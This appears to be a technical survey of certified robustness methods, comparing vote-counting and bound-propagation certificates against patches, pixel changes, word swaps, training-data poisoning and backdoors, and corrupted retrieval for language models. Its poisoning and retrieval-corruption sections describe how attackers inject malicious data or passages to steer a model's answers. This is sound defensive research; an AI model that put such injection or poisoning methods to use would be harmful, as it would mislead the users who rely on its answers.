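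Under the stricter 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the organisers penalise neither the tool that submitted the counterexample nor any tool that claimed a proof.

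Contradictory answers can therefore still both escape a penalty when the output lies very close to the boundary. The reference run also uses finite precision, so the organisers can make its verdict reproducible but not independent of the software. Proofs have no equally simple check. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program can verify.

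### What a vote count takes for granted

Rounding need not invalidate a structural certificate. Levine and Feizi state their voting theorems for any base classifier, which includes a network that rounds its sums and even one of the backdoored networks above. As long as the program rounds the same way each time, an unchanged view gets the same vote, and the count remains valid.

The votes must be consistent, though. If a vote depends on which other images share the batch, votes that the patch never touched could change during an attack. A defender could allow for q unstable votes by raising the required margin by 2q, but would need a reliable value for q.

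Hiding must also come before any step that mixes pixels. In the earlier example of 32 column votes, a patch 5 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide, the patch affects 8 votes and a 24–8 result can be certified. If the program first smooths the image by averaging each pixel with its immediate neighbours, the patch alters 7 columns of the smoothed image and affects 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 votes. The attacker can then turn 24–8 into 14–18, so the certificate is false. If the program instead subtracts the image's average brightness before hiding anything, a patch can alter every visible pixel in every band. It can then affect all 32 votes, so no certificate is possible.

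Resizing is the most likely source of this mistake. In their MRCert experiments, Zhou and colleagues enlarged all images to 224 by 224 pixels, including the 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 images. With linear interpolation, altering two neighbouring pixels in the original can change 21 columns of the enlarged image. A certificate for a 16-pixel patch would therefore cover an attack on only one original pixel, even though 16 enlarged pixels span the width of a little over two original ones. The certificates are valid for patches on the enlarged image, but anyone who applies them to the camera's original pixels has to redo this calculation.

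Masking defences rely on similar arithmetic and, as Xiang and colleagues state, on a conservative estimate of the patch's size. In the earlier example, with 32-pixel patches and masks that start 33 pixels apart, the masks had to be 64 pixels wide. If a programmer makes them 63 pixels wide, the first mask hides columns 0 to 62 and the second starts at column 33, so no mask fully covers a patch on columns 32 to 63. A clean image can still pass the agreement check and receive a certificate, but an attacker might use the pixels left visible to make all the predictions agree on a wrong label. Correctly sized masks could also fail to cover a patch that is 33 pixels wide, which would allow the same attack.

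Errors of this kind are easy to test for, because a 32-pixel patch has only 193 positions along a 224-pixel axis and a short program can check them all against the masks. Code that bounds a new type of layer over a continuous range of inputs can't be tested exhaustively in this way.

Defences with small receptive fields, such as BagCert, are slightly more exposed to rounding errors than those that hide pixels. Winograd convolution computes a tile of outputs from a shared tile of inputs. In exact arithmetic, contributions from outside an output's window cancel, but in floating-point arithmetic a tiny residue can remain. A patch could therefore, in principle, alter an output outside its dependency map. This would change a vote only if the local score were almost exactly at the voting threshold, and a simpler convolution algorithm avoids the problem.

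### After retraining

Retraining invalidates old certificates of either kind, but the voting theorem and its threshold stay the same, so the defender only has to count the new votes.

When a network changes, a bound-propagation verifier has to recompute the ranges, choose new slopes and, if it uses branch and bound, search again. Even converting a network from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic requires new bounds, because it changes the function the network computes. Column voting treats the converted network like any other base classifier and counts its votes.

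Changing the architecture increases the difference in how much each certificate requires you to trust. If developers replace a convolutional base classifier with a transformer, the voting proof stays the same, but a bound-propagation verifier may need new code for the new layers, and the pooling bug shows how such code can fail. Receptive-field defences fall in between because a new architecture requires a new dependency map.

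### Images that may already be attacked

The share of clean test images that PatchCleanser certifies is an estimate of how robust the deployed system will be. Xiang and colleagues say that the method does not aim to guarantee individual images "in the wild".

Voting can do more because its theorem is symmetric. Suppose a camera delivers an image that may contain a 5-pixel patch, and the column votes are 25 for "stop sign" and 7 for "speed limit". The margin of 18 exceeds the requirement of 16 or 17, so every image that differs from it only in one such patch gets the same label. The clean original is one of those images, so the attack, if there was one, did not change the label.

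The guarantee assumes that the received image is either clean or a clean image with one patch added, so it does not cover two patches or a patch larger than the certificate allows. The certified label can also be wrong, because a system that would have misread the clean sign can certify the same mistake on the attacked one.

It is also much harder to guarantee in advance that every attacked version of an image will earn a certificate. The attack can lower the margin by 16, and the remaining margin must be at least 16, so the clean image needs a margin of 32. With 32 columns, that requires a unanimous vote, and even a unanimous vote is enough only if the tie rule favours the winner.

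Masking defences that check agreement under every pair of masks can never certify an image on which the patch has fooled the underlying classifier, as the opening section explained. MRCert, from 2026, removes this limitation by using up to four masks at once. It labels a received image as follows:

1. If the predictions under all pairs of masks match the prediction without masks, it returns that label.
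2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label never changes when any two further masks are added, and returns that label.
3. Failing that, it looks for two masks whose joint label never changes when any two further masks are added, and returns that label.
4. If none of these checks succeeds, it returns the prediction without masks.

A label from the first step gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every set of three masks. A label from the second step gets one if it meets a stricter condition: for some mask m₁, it stays the same whichever three further masks are added.

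Let L be the certified label of the attacked image. For any other image that differs from the attacked one by one patch, such as the clean original, some mask m₂ hides the difference. The two images are therefore identical under m₁ and m₂ together, and adding any two further masks still gives L.

Now suppose the procedure returned a different label for the other image in one of its first three steps. That label would have to hold under every pair of masks in the first step, or after adding any two extra masks in the second or third. But m₁ and m₂ are one such pair and give L, a contradiction. The procedure never reaches the fourth step, because m₁ and m₂ themselves pass the third.

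The table gives percentages for clean ImageNet images. The last column is the share that the defence labels correctly and whose patched versions are all certain to receive both the right label and a certificate. PatchCURE is an efficient masking defence, and the voting system is the voting half of CrossCert.

| Defence | Patch width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even when patched |
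|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| Voting | 32 | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with real patches. Among those where a 16-pixel patch fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%. But PatchCURE returned the right label more often overall, for 62.2% of the images with 32-pixel patches compared with 49.0% for MRCert. PatchCURE suits a system that must always act on an answer, while MRCert suits one that can hand uncertified images to a person. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, MRCert has no advantage over voting in the last column (28.2%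 against 28.6%), though its clean accuracy is still about eight points higher.

Bound-propagation certificates for l-infinity perturbations can also cover received images, but the verifier then has to run on every one within the application's time limit.

### Sound parts, unsound whole

A cascade combines several certified models by trying them on an image in a fixed order. It returns the first certified answer with its certificate, or the last model's answer if none can certify. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that such a cascade can issue false certificates even when every certificate from its members is true.

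Two models are enough to show this. Let x and x′ be two images within the allowed distance of each other:

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | speed limit, not certified | stop, certified | stop, certified |
| x′ | speed limit, certified | stop, not certified | speed limit, certified |

Neither model changes its answer between the two images, so both individual certificates are true. But the attacker can change which model's answer the cascade returns, and neither certificate covers that choice.

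Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by searching for inputs that shift this choice. For the most vulnerable cascade, they found successful attacks on 88% of the images it had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. For almost all the cascades, accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of their best single member.

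The same flaw would affect a system that tried column voting first and switched to a network with computed bounds whenever the vote was too close. Even if both parts had perfect certificates, an attacker might push the vote margin across the threshold and change which part answers.

A combination of models is sound only if its rule for choosing an answer doesn't depend on which models can certify. Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting. In the simplest case, three models always vote, whether or not they can certify. If two of them have certificates for "stop", both will still vote "stop" after any allowed attack, so the majority cannot change. This certifies fewer images than a cascade reports as certified, because a certificate from one model is no longer enough.

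## Which attacks each kind can express

The two kinds of certificate suit different threat models because a structural certificate needs some evidence that the attacker cannot affect, while a bound-propagation certificate needs a set of inputs that simple ranges can enclose without including too many others. These requirements also explain why vote counting works for some problems unrelated to images, such as poisoned training data.

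### Changes to every pixel

On a 32 by 32 image with column voting, an l-infinity attacker can alter pixels in all 32 bands and so affect all 32 votes. Levine and Feizi's theorem then requires a lead of 64, twice the number of affected votes, but a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 32. BagCert's position-by-position test also fails, because no unaffected votes remain to provide a lead. Masks don't help either, since only a mask over the whole image would hide the attack.

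Reducing ε makes no difference, because ε does not appear in the theorem. The theorem must hold for every base classifier, including those that react to tiny changes. Suppose a base classifier votes "cat" when the top-left visible pixel is at least 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. If that pixel is exactly 0.5 in every band, darkening the image by 0.001 turns 32 votes for "cat" into 32 for "dog". Ruling this out requires a limit on how strongly the base classifier reacts to small changes, and a dependency map contains no such limit.

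In bound propagation, by contrast, the ranges at every layer narrow as ε shrinks, and the output ranges approach the network's actual scores as ε approaches zero. Every correctly classified image with a positive margin therefore has some ε, possibly tiny, at which even IBP certifies it. In the earlier two-neuron example, the correct class scores 2.5, and IBP limits the rival's score to 4ε for inputs within ε of zero, so it can certify any ε below 0.625, half the true limit of 1.25. Chiang and colleagues also adapted IBP's first layer to attacks on a few scattered pixels, and boxes around word embeddings can cover word substitutions.

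Rotations and camera movements also change every pixel, so voting over hidden regions fails for them. A verifier can instead compute bounds over the few numbers that describe the movement. Ladner and colleagues include two such benchmarks. MetaRoom uses a detailed 3D scan of a room to find each pixel's lowest and highest value as the camera moves by up to 0.01 millimetres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The resulting box lets the pixels vary independently, so it also contains images that no camera position could produce. The other benchmark avoids this by placing an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier and bounding both together. The ranges then apply to the generator's inputs, which control how far it shears the digit, and the certificate covers only images the generator can produce.

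### A box for every patch position

For a patch at a known position, the first box lets each pixel inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and fixes every other pixel at its actual value. This describes the attack exactly. But the attacker chooses the position, and a single box for all positions would have to let every pixel range from 0 to 1, since each one lies inside some possible patch. That box would contain every possible image, so only a network that gives every image the same answer could be certified.

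Chiang and colleagues therefore compute bounds for each position separately and keep the lowest margin. An m by m patch on an N by N image requires

$$(N - m + 1)^2 \ \text{boxes}.$$

A 5 by 5 patch can occupy 28² = 784 positions on a 32 by 32 image, and a 32 by 32 patch can occupy 193² = 37,249 positions on a 224 by 224 image.

Larger boxes can cover several patch positions at once. PatchCleanser's 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, cover every position of a 32-pixel patch, so 36 boxes of that size could replace the 37,249 single-position boxes. However, each box would let 4,096 pixels vary instead of 1,024, which would make the bounds looser.

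Voting does not require a list of patch positions, which is a larger advantage over bound propagation when there are two patches. In the BagCert version where one 5 by 5 patch affects at most 121 of 1,024 votes, two patches affect at most 242, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 242 among the unaffected votes. Bound propagation would need a box for each of the 306,936 pairs of positions.

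An l2 certificate covers changes in every direction, including those confined to a small square, so it might seem to avoid the problem of unknown positions. But a patch moves the image too far. A 5 by 5 colour patch contains 75 values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the l2 distance can reach

$$\sqrt{5 \times 5 \times 3 \times 1^2} = \sqrt{75} \approx 8.7.$$

Every value between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 away from one end of the range, so the attacker can always move the image by at least half the maximum distance, or 4.3. The Lipschitz certificates described earlier have radii of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and at most 1 on ImageNet. A 32 by 32 colour patch can move an image by up to 55.4.

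A certificate with an l2 radius of 8.7 would have to cover far more than patches. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker with that budget could instead change all 3,072 colour values by about 40 brightness levels each, five times the larger l-infinity budget in the earlier CIFAR-10 results.

### Rules about a network's outputs

A vote certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. Many safety requirements instead specify what the output must be for every input in a region, and proving them requires access to the network's weights.

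ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions, is the standard example. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, scores five possible advisories, and issues the one with the lowest score. A rule might require the network never to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. The verifier encloses all such situations in a box and must prove that, everywhere in the box, some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". Ladner and colleagues describe ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 verification problems. Because there are only five inputs, a verifier can split the box into smaller ones when its first bounds are too loose. Voting cannot help here, because all five inputs can vary at once.

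Other benchmarks in the same competition use networks that output a quantity instead of a class. One, from Collins Aerospace, uses a network that predicts how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its properties require the prediction to stay within a given range when the sensor readings are within certain limits. Others require monotonicity, meaning that shifting the inputs in a given direction must never move the prediction the wrong way.

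Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the same network. Separate intervals for each run would lose the connection between them, as in the earlier x − x example, whereas linear bounds let their shared terms cancel.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy that is lowest at the target state. If every step of the controlled flight lowers V, the quadrotor keeps approaching its target. In its simplest form, the condition is

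$$V(x_{\text{next}}) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ with } c_1 < V(x) < c_2.$$

The verifier treats the controller, a model of the quadrotor's motion, and V as one network with six inputs, and bounds the difference over a ring of states. The motion model is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the physics, so the proof applies to the real quadrotor only as far as the imitation is accurate.

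Bound propagation can also handle uncertain weights, such as weights that have been rounded to fewer digits. If a weight lies in [0.9, 1.1] and its input lies in [2, 3], their product lies in [1.8, 3.3], and the calculation continues with that interval. The verification tool NNV supports perturbed weights. Voting can't certify against such changes when a single network produces all the votes, because altering one weight may change every vote. If each vote came from a separate network, an attack on one network would change at most one vote.

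### Poisoned training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use separate networks to certify against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Their method, DPA, works like column voting, with examples in place of pixels:

1. A hash function converts each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k parts.
2. The developer trains k base classifiers, each on one part only.
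3. Each classifier casts one vote on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If class c wins with n_c votes, its certificate covers

$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big( n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c] \big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions and removals in total. The term in square brackets again accounts for ties. Altering an image or its label counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion, because the altered example may land in a different part. If 31 of 50 classifiers vote for the winner and 12 for its closest rival, the certificate covers nine insertions or removals, or four altered examples.

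The certificate guarantees that no allowed change to the training data alters the answer for this one input. It also holds if the attacker has already poisoned the data. If the received data differ from the clean data by at most ρ̄(x) insertions and removals, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to backdoor attacks, in which poisoned examples teach a network to react to a trigger that the attacker later adds to test images. The extension assumes the trigger would not work on an ensemble trained on clean data.

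The count is valid only if nothing else connects the parts. If examples were assigned to parts in order of arrival, inserting one at the front could move every later example into a different part. A hash that depends only on the example itself prevents this. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. They adapted existing training code that scaled images using statistics from the entire training set, which would have let one poisoned image influence every classifier, so they computed these statistics separately for each part.

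The last column of the table gives the number of insertions and removals at which DPA's certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Training images per classifier | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
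| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

With k classifiers, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes, so a large guarantee needs many classifiers, and each then learns from few examples. On MNIST, 20 images per classifier are enough for a good vote. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of classifiers from 50 to 250 makes them so much worse that the certificates shrink. If the attacker can change only labels, all the classifiers can share image features learned without labels. The CIFAR-10 certificate then rises to 392 altered labels, but it doesn't hold if the attacker can also change the images.

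*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by training several classifiers on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture holds and the base classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

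The certificates also understate robustness across a whole test set, because they let the attacker choose different poison for each test image, when a real attacker has to poison the training data once for all of them. Ooi's *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* accounts for this by solving one optimisation problem for a batch of test images, and certifies up to 14% more of them than DPA does individually. As with the collective certificates for graphs, this guarantees how many predictions survive, but not which ones.

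Bound propagation offers a different approach that analyses ordinary training instead of replacing it with an ensemble. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a range [θ_L, θ_U] for every weight throughout training. Each training step moves the weights by a small multiple α of the gradient, averaged over a batch of examples. The method computes a range [Δ_L, Δ_U] that contains this gradient for all weights reached so far and all allowed poisoning of the batch. It then updates the weight ranges:

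$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha \Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha \Delta_L.$$

After training, an extension of CROWN bounds the scores over all weights in the final ranges. If one class has the highest score for all these weights, no allowed poisoning could have changed the prediction. The guarantee covers up to n poisoned examples in every batch, whereas DPA limits the total number of changes across the dataset. The guarantee covers the addition of arbitrary examples only if training clips each example's gradient.

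Subtracting the two updates shows that each step widens a weight's range by α(Δ_U − Δ_L), so the ranges never shrink. Suppose a weight lies in [0.9, 1.1], its gradient equals its own value, and α is 0.1. A real training step multiplies the weight by 0.9, which narrows the range to [0.81, 0.99]. The update rule for the bounds gives [0.79, 1.01] because it combines the smallest weight with the largest gradient and the largest weight with the smallest gradient. This widening helps explain why useful guarantees often require larger batches and shorter training than usual.

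On MNIST with altered labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their method outperformed DPA, though DPA needed 3,000 models. But their method can handle an attacker who changes every training example slightly, as in one of their experiments on household electricity use. Such an attacker would alter every part of DPA's training data, so none of its votes could be relied on, just as small changes to every pixel defeat column voting. The method can also bound numerical errors, and Sosnin and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts steering angles.

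The two approaches can be combined. If bounds prove that one poisoned example can't change a base classifier's vote, the attacker must poison at least two to change it. Ooi explores this combination. One difficulty is that partitioning leaves each classifier with few examples, while the bounds work best with large batches.

### Corrupted search results

Many language-model systems retrieve passages from the web or a document collection and base their answers on them. When the model reads all the passages together, one malicious passage can determine the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. They assume an attacker who can inject up to k′ passages, with any content and at any rank, into the top k.

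For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote over the retrieved passages. An attacker who injects k′ passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked of the original k and leaves the other k − k′ unchanged. If the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes among the remaining original passages, the attacker cannot overturn it. With ten passages and one injection, nine original passages remain, and a lead of two votes is enough. This is essentially BagCert's test, with passages instead of local outputs. Using the language model Mistral-7B on 100 questions, the system answered 81% correctly without an attack and had certified correct answers for 71%.

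Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. Xiang and colleagues therefore extract keywords from each answer, keep those that appear often enough, and ask the model to answer again using only these keywords. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers and the attacker can inject one passage. Keywords in three or more of the unchanged answers always survive and those in fewer than two never do, so the attacker controls only whether keywords in exactly two survive. The verifier runs the model on every combination of these undecided keywords and keeps the worst result. On short-answer questions with Mistral-7B, this method reached 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy.

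For longer texts, another version has the model predict the next word from each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities for each possible word. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so k′ malicious passages can reduce the leading word's advantage by at most k′. A word that leads by more than k′ is certain to be chosen if the system always takes the word with the highest total.

These guarantees apply to the final answer and assume that the search engine retrieves only a few malicious passages. When half of the ten passages are malicious, certified accuracy falls to zero. The verifier also needs the clean passages and a known correct answer, so the percentages estimate the system's robustness in use but do not certify answers to users' questions. Isolating passages has a drawback similar to that of hiding pixels, because the model cannot combine facts from separate passages. Grouping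 passages helps, but leaves fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It links documents that contradict each other and keeps the largest set without any contradictions. Under its assumptions about how often contradictions appear, the probability that this set includes a malicious document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

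### The threat models side by side

The table shows which guarantees each approach can express, regardless of how many inputs it certifies in practice.

| What may change | Structural certificate | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by at most ε | None, because every vote is affected | One box of radius ε |
| All pixels in one patch | Vote count or masks | One full-range box per position |
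| Camera angle or position | None from hiding regions | Ranges for the movement or the resulting pixels |
| Any input within a region, with a rule for the output | None | Bounds on the outputs named in the rule |
| The weights of one network, within given ranges | None, because every vote is affected | Ranges for the weights |
| A few training examples | Vote of classifiers trained on separate parts | Ranges for the weights throughout training |
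| Every training example, slightly | None, because every part is affected | Ranges for the weights throughout training |
| A few retrieved passages | Separate answers, combined by counting | Full range for every injected word |

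## How much each certifies when both face the same attack

Researchers have tested computed bounds and vote counts on the same data against three kinds of attack: patches, a few changed pixels, and swapped words. Most of these comparisons date from 2019 to 2022. Bounds certified more of the handwritten digits in MNIST, while votes certified more of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For text, which method certified more depended on the words the attacker could use.

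### Training against every patch position

Chiang and colleagues trained networks for their patch certificate with the ordinary IBP loss, but they gave each rival class its worst margin over all patch positions. For a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, this requires bounding the network 784 times per training image.

One training shortcut, random-patch training, computes bounds for only a few random positions. Another, guided-patch training, relies on the fact that the loss needs at most one worst position per class. A separate U-Net predicts the margins at all positions, and the method uses these predictions to pick one position for each class. Neither shortcut weakens the certificates, because the verifier still checks every position after training.

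The table gives averages over three small networks for 5 by 5 patches.

| Positions used in training | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 training, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.4% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 24.1% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10 random | 49.6% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | 53.1% | 18.8% | 3.7 |

(In their main comparison, Chiang and colleagues give a CIFAR-10 average of 24.9%, but in their detailed results only the best of the three networks reaches that figure.)

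With the same network, the shortcuts certify fewer images, but they make it practical to train larger networks. The largest had five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. Training it on all positions would have taken about 15 days, while training on 20 random positions took 15.4 hours and certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images. With 20 guided positions, the network certified 29.6%, so the U-Net's predictions did not help at this size.

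### Patches

In 2020, Levine and Feizi compared their column voting with these results. The table adds BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura tested on the same task. All figures are for 5 by 5 patches.

| Dataset | Method | Certified | Clean | Training, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IBP | 60.4% | 92.0% | 8.4 |
| MNIST | Column voting | 52.4% | 96.5% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | IBP | 30.3% | 47.8% | 15.4 |
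| CIFAR-10 | Column voting | 57.6% | 83.8% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BagCert | 60% | 86% | – |

On CIFAR-10, column voting certified more images than the IBP network classified correctly without any attack, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified as many images for that network.

On MNIST, IBP certified eight points more. This slightly understates its lead, because the 60.4% is an average of three networks. The best of them, with a single hidden layer, certified 62.0% with a clean accuracy of 94.0%. The 8.4 hours given for training is probably elapsed time, since Chiang and colleagues trained on four GPUs and their detailed results average 33.6 GPU hours.

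BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds on one GPU. Column voting took 28 seconds, and voting over square blocks took 788 seconds. BagCert's network had 47 million parameters, compared with 11 million for column voting.

These results are for square patches, and the ranking can change with the shape. Chiang and colleagues tested their large CIFAR-10 network, trained only on squares, against straight lines of 25 pixels. Certified accuracy fell only from 30.3% to 29.0%, but in the same test on MNIST it fell from 59.7% to 32.4%. IBP would probably beat column voting against wide, flat patches, where column voting certifies almost nothing, but it would not beat every structural certificate. BagCert, which uses square windows, certified at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images for every rectangular shape of 24 pixels that Metzen and Yatsura tried.

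### A few pixels anywhere

A sparse attacker can change a fixed number of pixels, to any values, anywhere in the image. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten pixels from an MNIST digit, so a verifier can't compute bounds for each choice. Chiang and colleagues avoid the list by changing only the first layer of the calculation. A pixel value can change by at most 1, so k changes can move neuron i by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights:

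$$(Wx + b)_i - \sum_{j \in T_i} |W_{ij}| \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; (Wx + b)_i + \sum_{j \in T_i} |W_{ij}|,$$

where T_i contains the positions of those k weights. The later layers use ordinary IBP.

This bound is loose because it allows a different set of k pixels for each neuron, while a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole network. It is loosest for convolutional networks. A neuron with a 3 by 3 filter depends on nine pixels of a grey image, so with ten changes the bound assumes the attacker can overwrite the input of every neuron at once. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the filters for CIFAR-10 to up to 13 by 13, but their best convolutional network certified 15.3% of images against ten changes, compared with 25.6% for a fully connected network with one hidden layer.

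The voting method in this comparison is the scattered-pixel defence from Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. It takes a vote over 10,000 random ablations, each with k visible pixels. If an image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them, the share of ablations that show at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

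The winning class needs more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, where Δ is the share of ablations that the changed pixels affect. With 45 of MNIST's 784 pixels visible in each ablation, Δ is about 6% for one changed pixel and about 45% for ten, so the required share of the vote rises from about 56% to about 95%.

| Changed pixels | MNIST, IBP | MNIST, random ablation | CIFAR-10, IBP | CIFAR-10, random ablation |
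|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

These certified accuracies come from very different networks. Chiang and colleagues used the fully connected network and trained it separately for each number of changes. Levine and Feizi used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their certificates hold only with 95% confidence.

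A different number of visible pixels would not have changed the outcome for voting on MNIST. Levine and Feizi tried 20 settings, and the best had a median certificate of eight changed pixels, so none could certify half of the digits against ten.

The CIFAR-10 figures for random ablation and IBP may be misleading. Chiang and colleagues list random ablation with a clean accuracy of 78.3% in all three rows, which matches the version that keeps 75 pixels. With ten changed pixels, Δ is about 0.53 for that version, so it can't certify any image. The 45.0% probably comes from the version that keeps 50 pixels, which has a clean accuracy of 74.2%. The formula for IBP's first layer counts input values rather than pixels, and a colour pixel has three values. If the code follows the formula, the IBP results on CIFAR-10 are for a weaker attacker, and voting's real lead over IBP is larger than the table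 shows.

### Swapped words

In a word-substitution attack, the attacker can replace any word of a text with a similar one from a fixed list. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used IBP to certify networks that judge whether an IMDB film review is positive. The median review in its data has 10³¹ allowed versions. The networks represent each word as a vector, so for each word the verifier finds the smallest box containing the vectors of that word and all its substitutes, then propagates the boxes as usual.

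Their best network, a shallow convolutional one, certified 74.2% of reviews. A search for harmful substitutions left 75.0% correct, so at most 0.8% of reviews were robust but uncertified. But the training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The training also had to adjust the word vectors so that each list of substitutes fitted tightly in a box. Without that step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the development data.

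A vote over partly hidden texts can't certify against this attack, because the attack affects every vote, just as small changes to every pixel do. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead takes a vote over randomly altered texts, replacing every word in each copy with a random choice from up to 100 related words. This is a form of randomized smoothing, so it isn't structural in the strict sense.

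The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. Let q_j be the smallest share of its replacement set that word j has in common with any of its allowed substitutes. An attack can change a class's share of the vote by at most

$$1 - \prod_j q_j,$$

and the winner's lead has to exceed twice this amount. Suppose 20 words have an overlap of 0.98 and the others have identical sets. The product is about 0.67, so the attack can shift a third of the vote and the winner needs a lead of more than 66 percentage points. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

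When both used the same type of convolutional network, the voting method certified 81.2% of IMDB reviews, compared with 79.7% for the IBP method of Jia and colleagues. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 24.9% and 14.0%. The voting method could also use BERT, a large pretrained language model, which raised its IMDB result to 87.4%.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison using the substitution list of Jia and colleagues, which it describes as more complicated than the one in *SAFER*. In both comparisons, the attacker could change every word.

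| Method | Network | IMDB, list from *SAFER* | IMDB, list from Jia and colleagues | Yelp, list from Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Shallow convolutional | 79.7% | 68.6% | 83.8% |
| Random swaps | Convolutional | 81.2% | – | – |
| Random swaps | BERT | 87.4% | 69.2% | 80.6% |
| CISS | IBP encoder and BERT | – | 76.5% | 90.6% |

With the harder list, a shallow network with IBP matched a vote by BERT on IMDB and beat it on Yelp. Zhao and colleagues also tried IBP on BERT itself, but the bounds were too loose to use.

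The overlap condition probably explains why the list matters so much to voting. Jia and colleagues found that merging all words connected by chains of substitutes would put 19,122 of the vocabulary's 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Small replacement sets drawn from such a group overlap too little, and large ones contain words that reverse the meaning of a review. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum set size from 100 to 1,000, clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

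CISS, Zhao and colleagues' method, does better by combining the two proofs. A shallow encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and IBP bounds how far any allowed substitution can move them. This bound stays fairly tight because the intervals pass through only a few layers. BERT then classifies noisy copies of the encoded text, and the most common label is the prediction. Randomized smoothing gives a distance the encoding can move without changing that prediction. The review is certified, with 99.9% confidence, if that distance is at least as large as the IBP bound.

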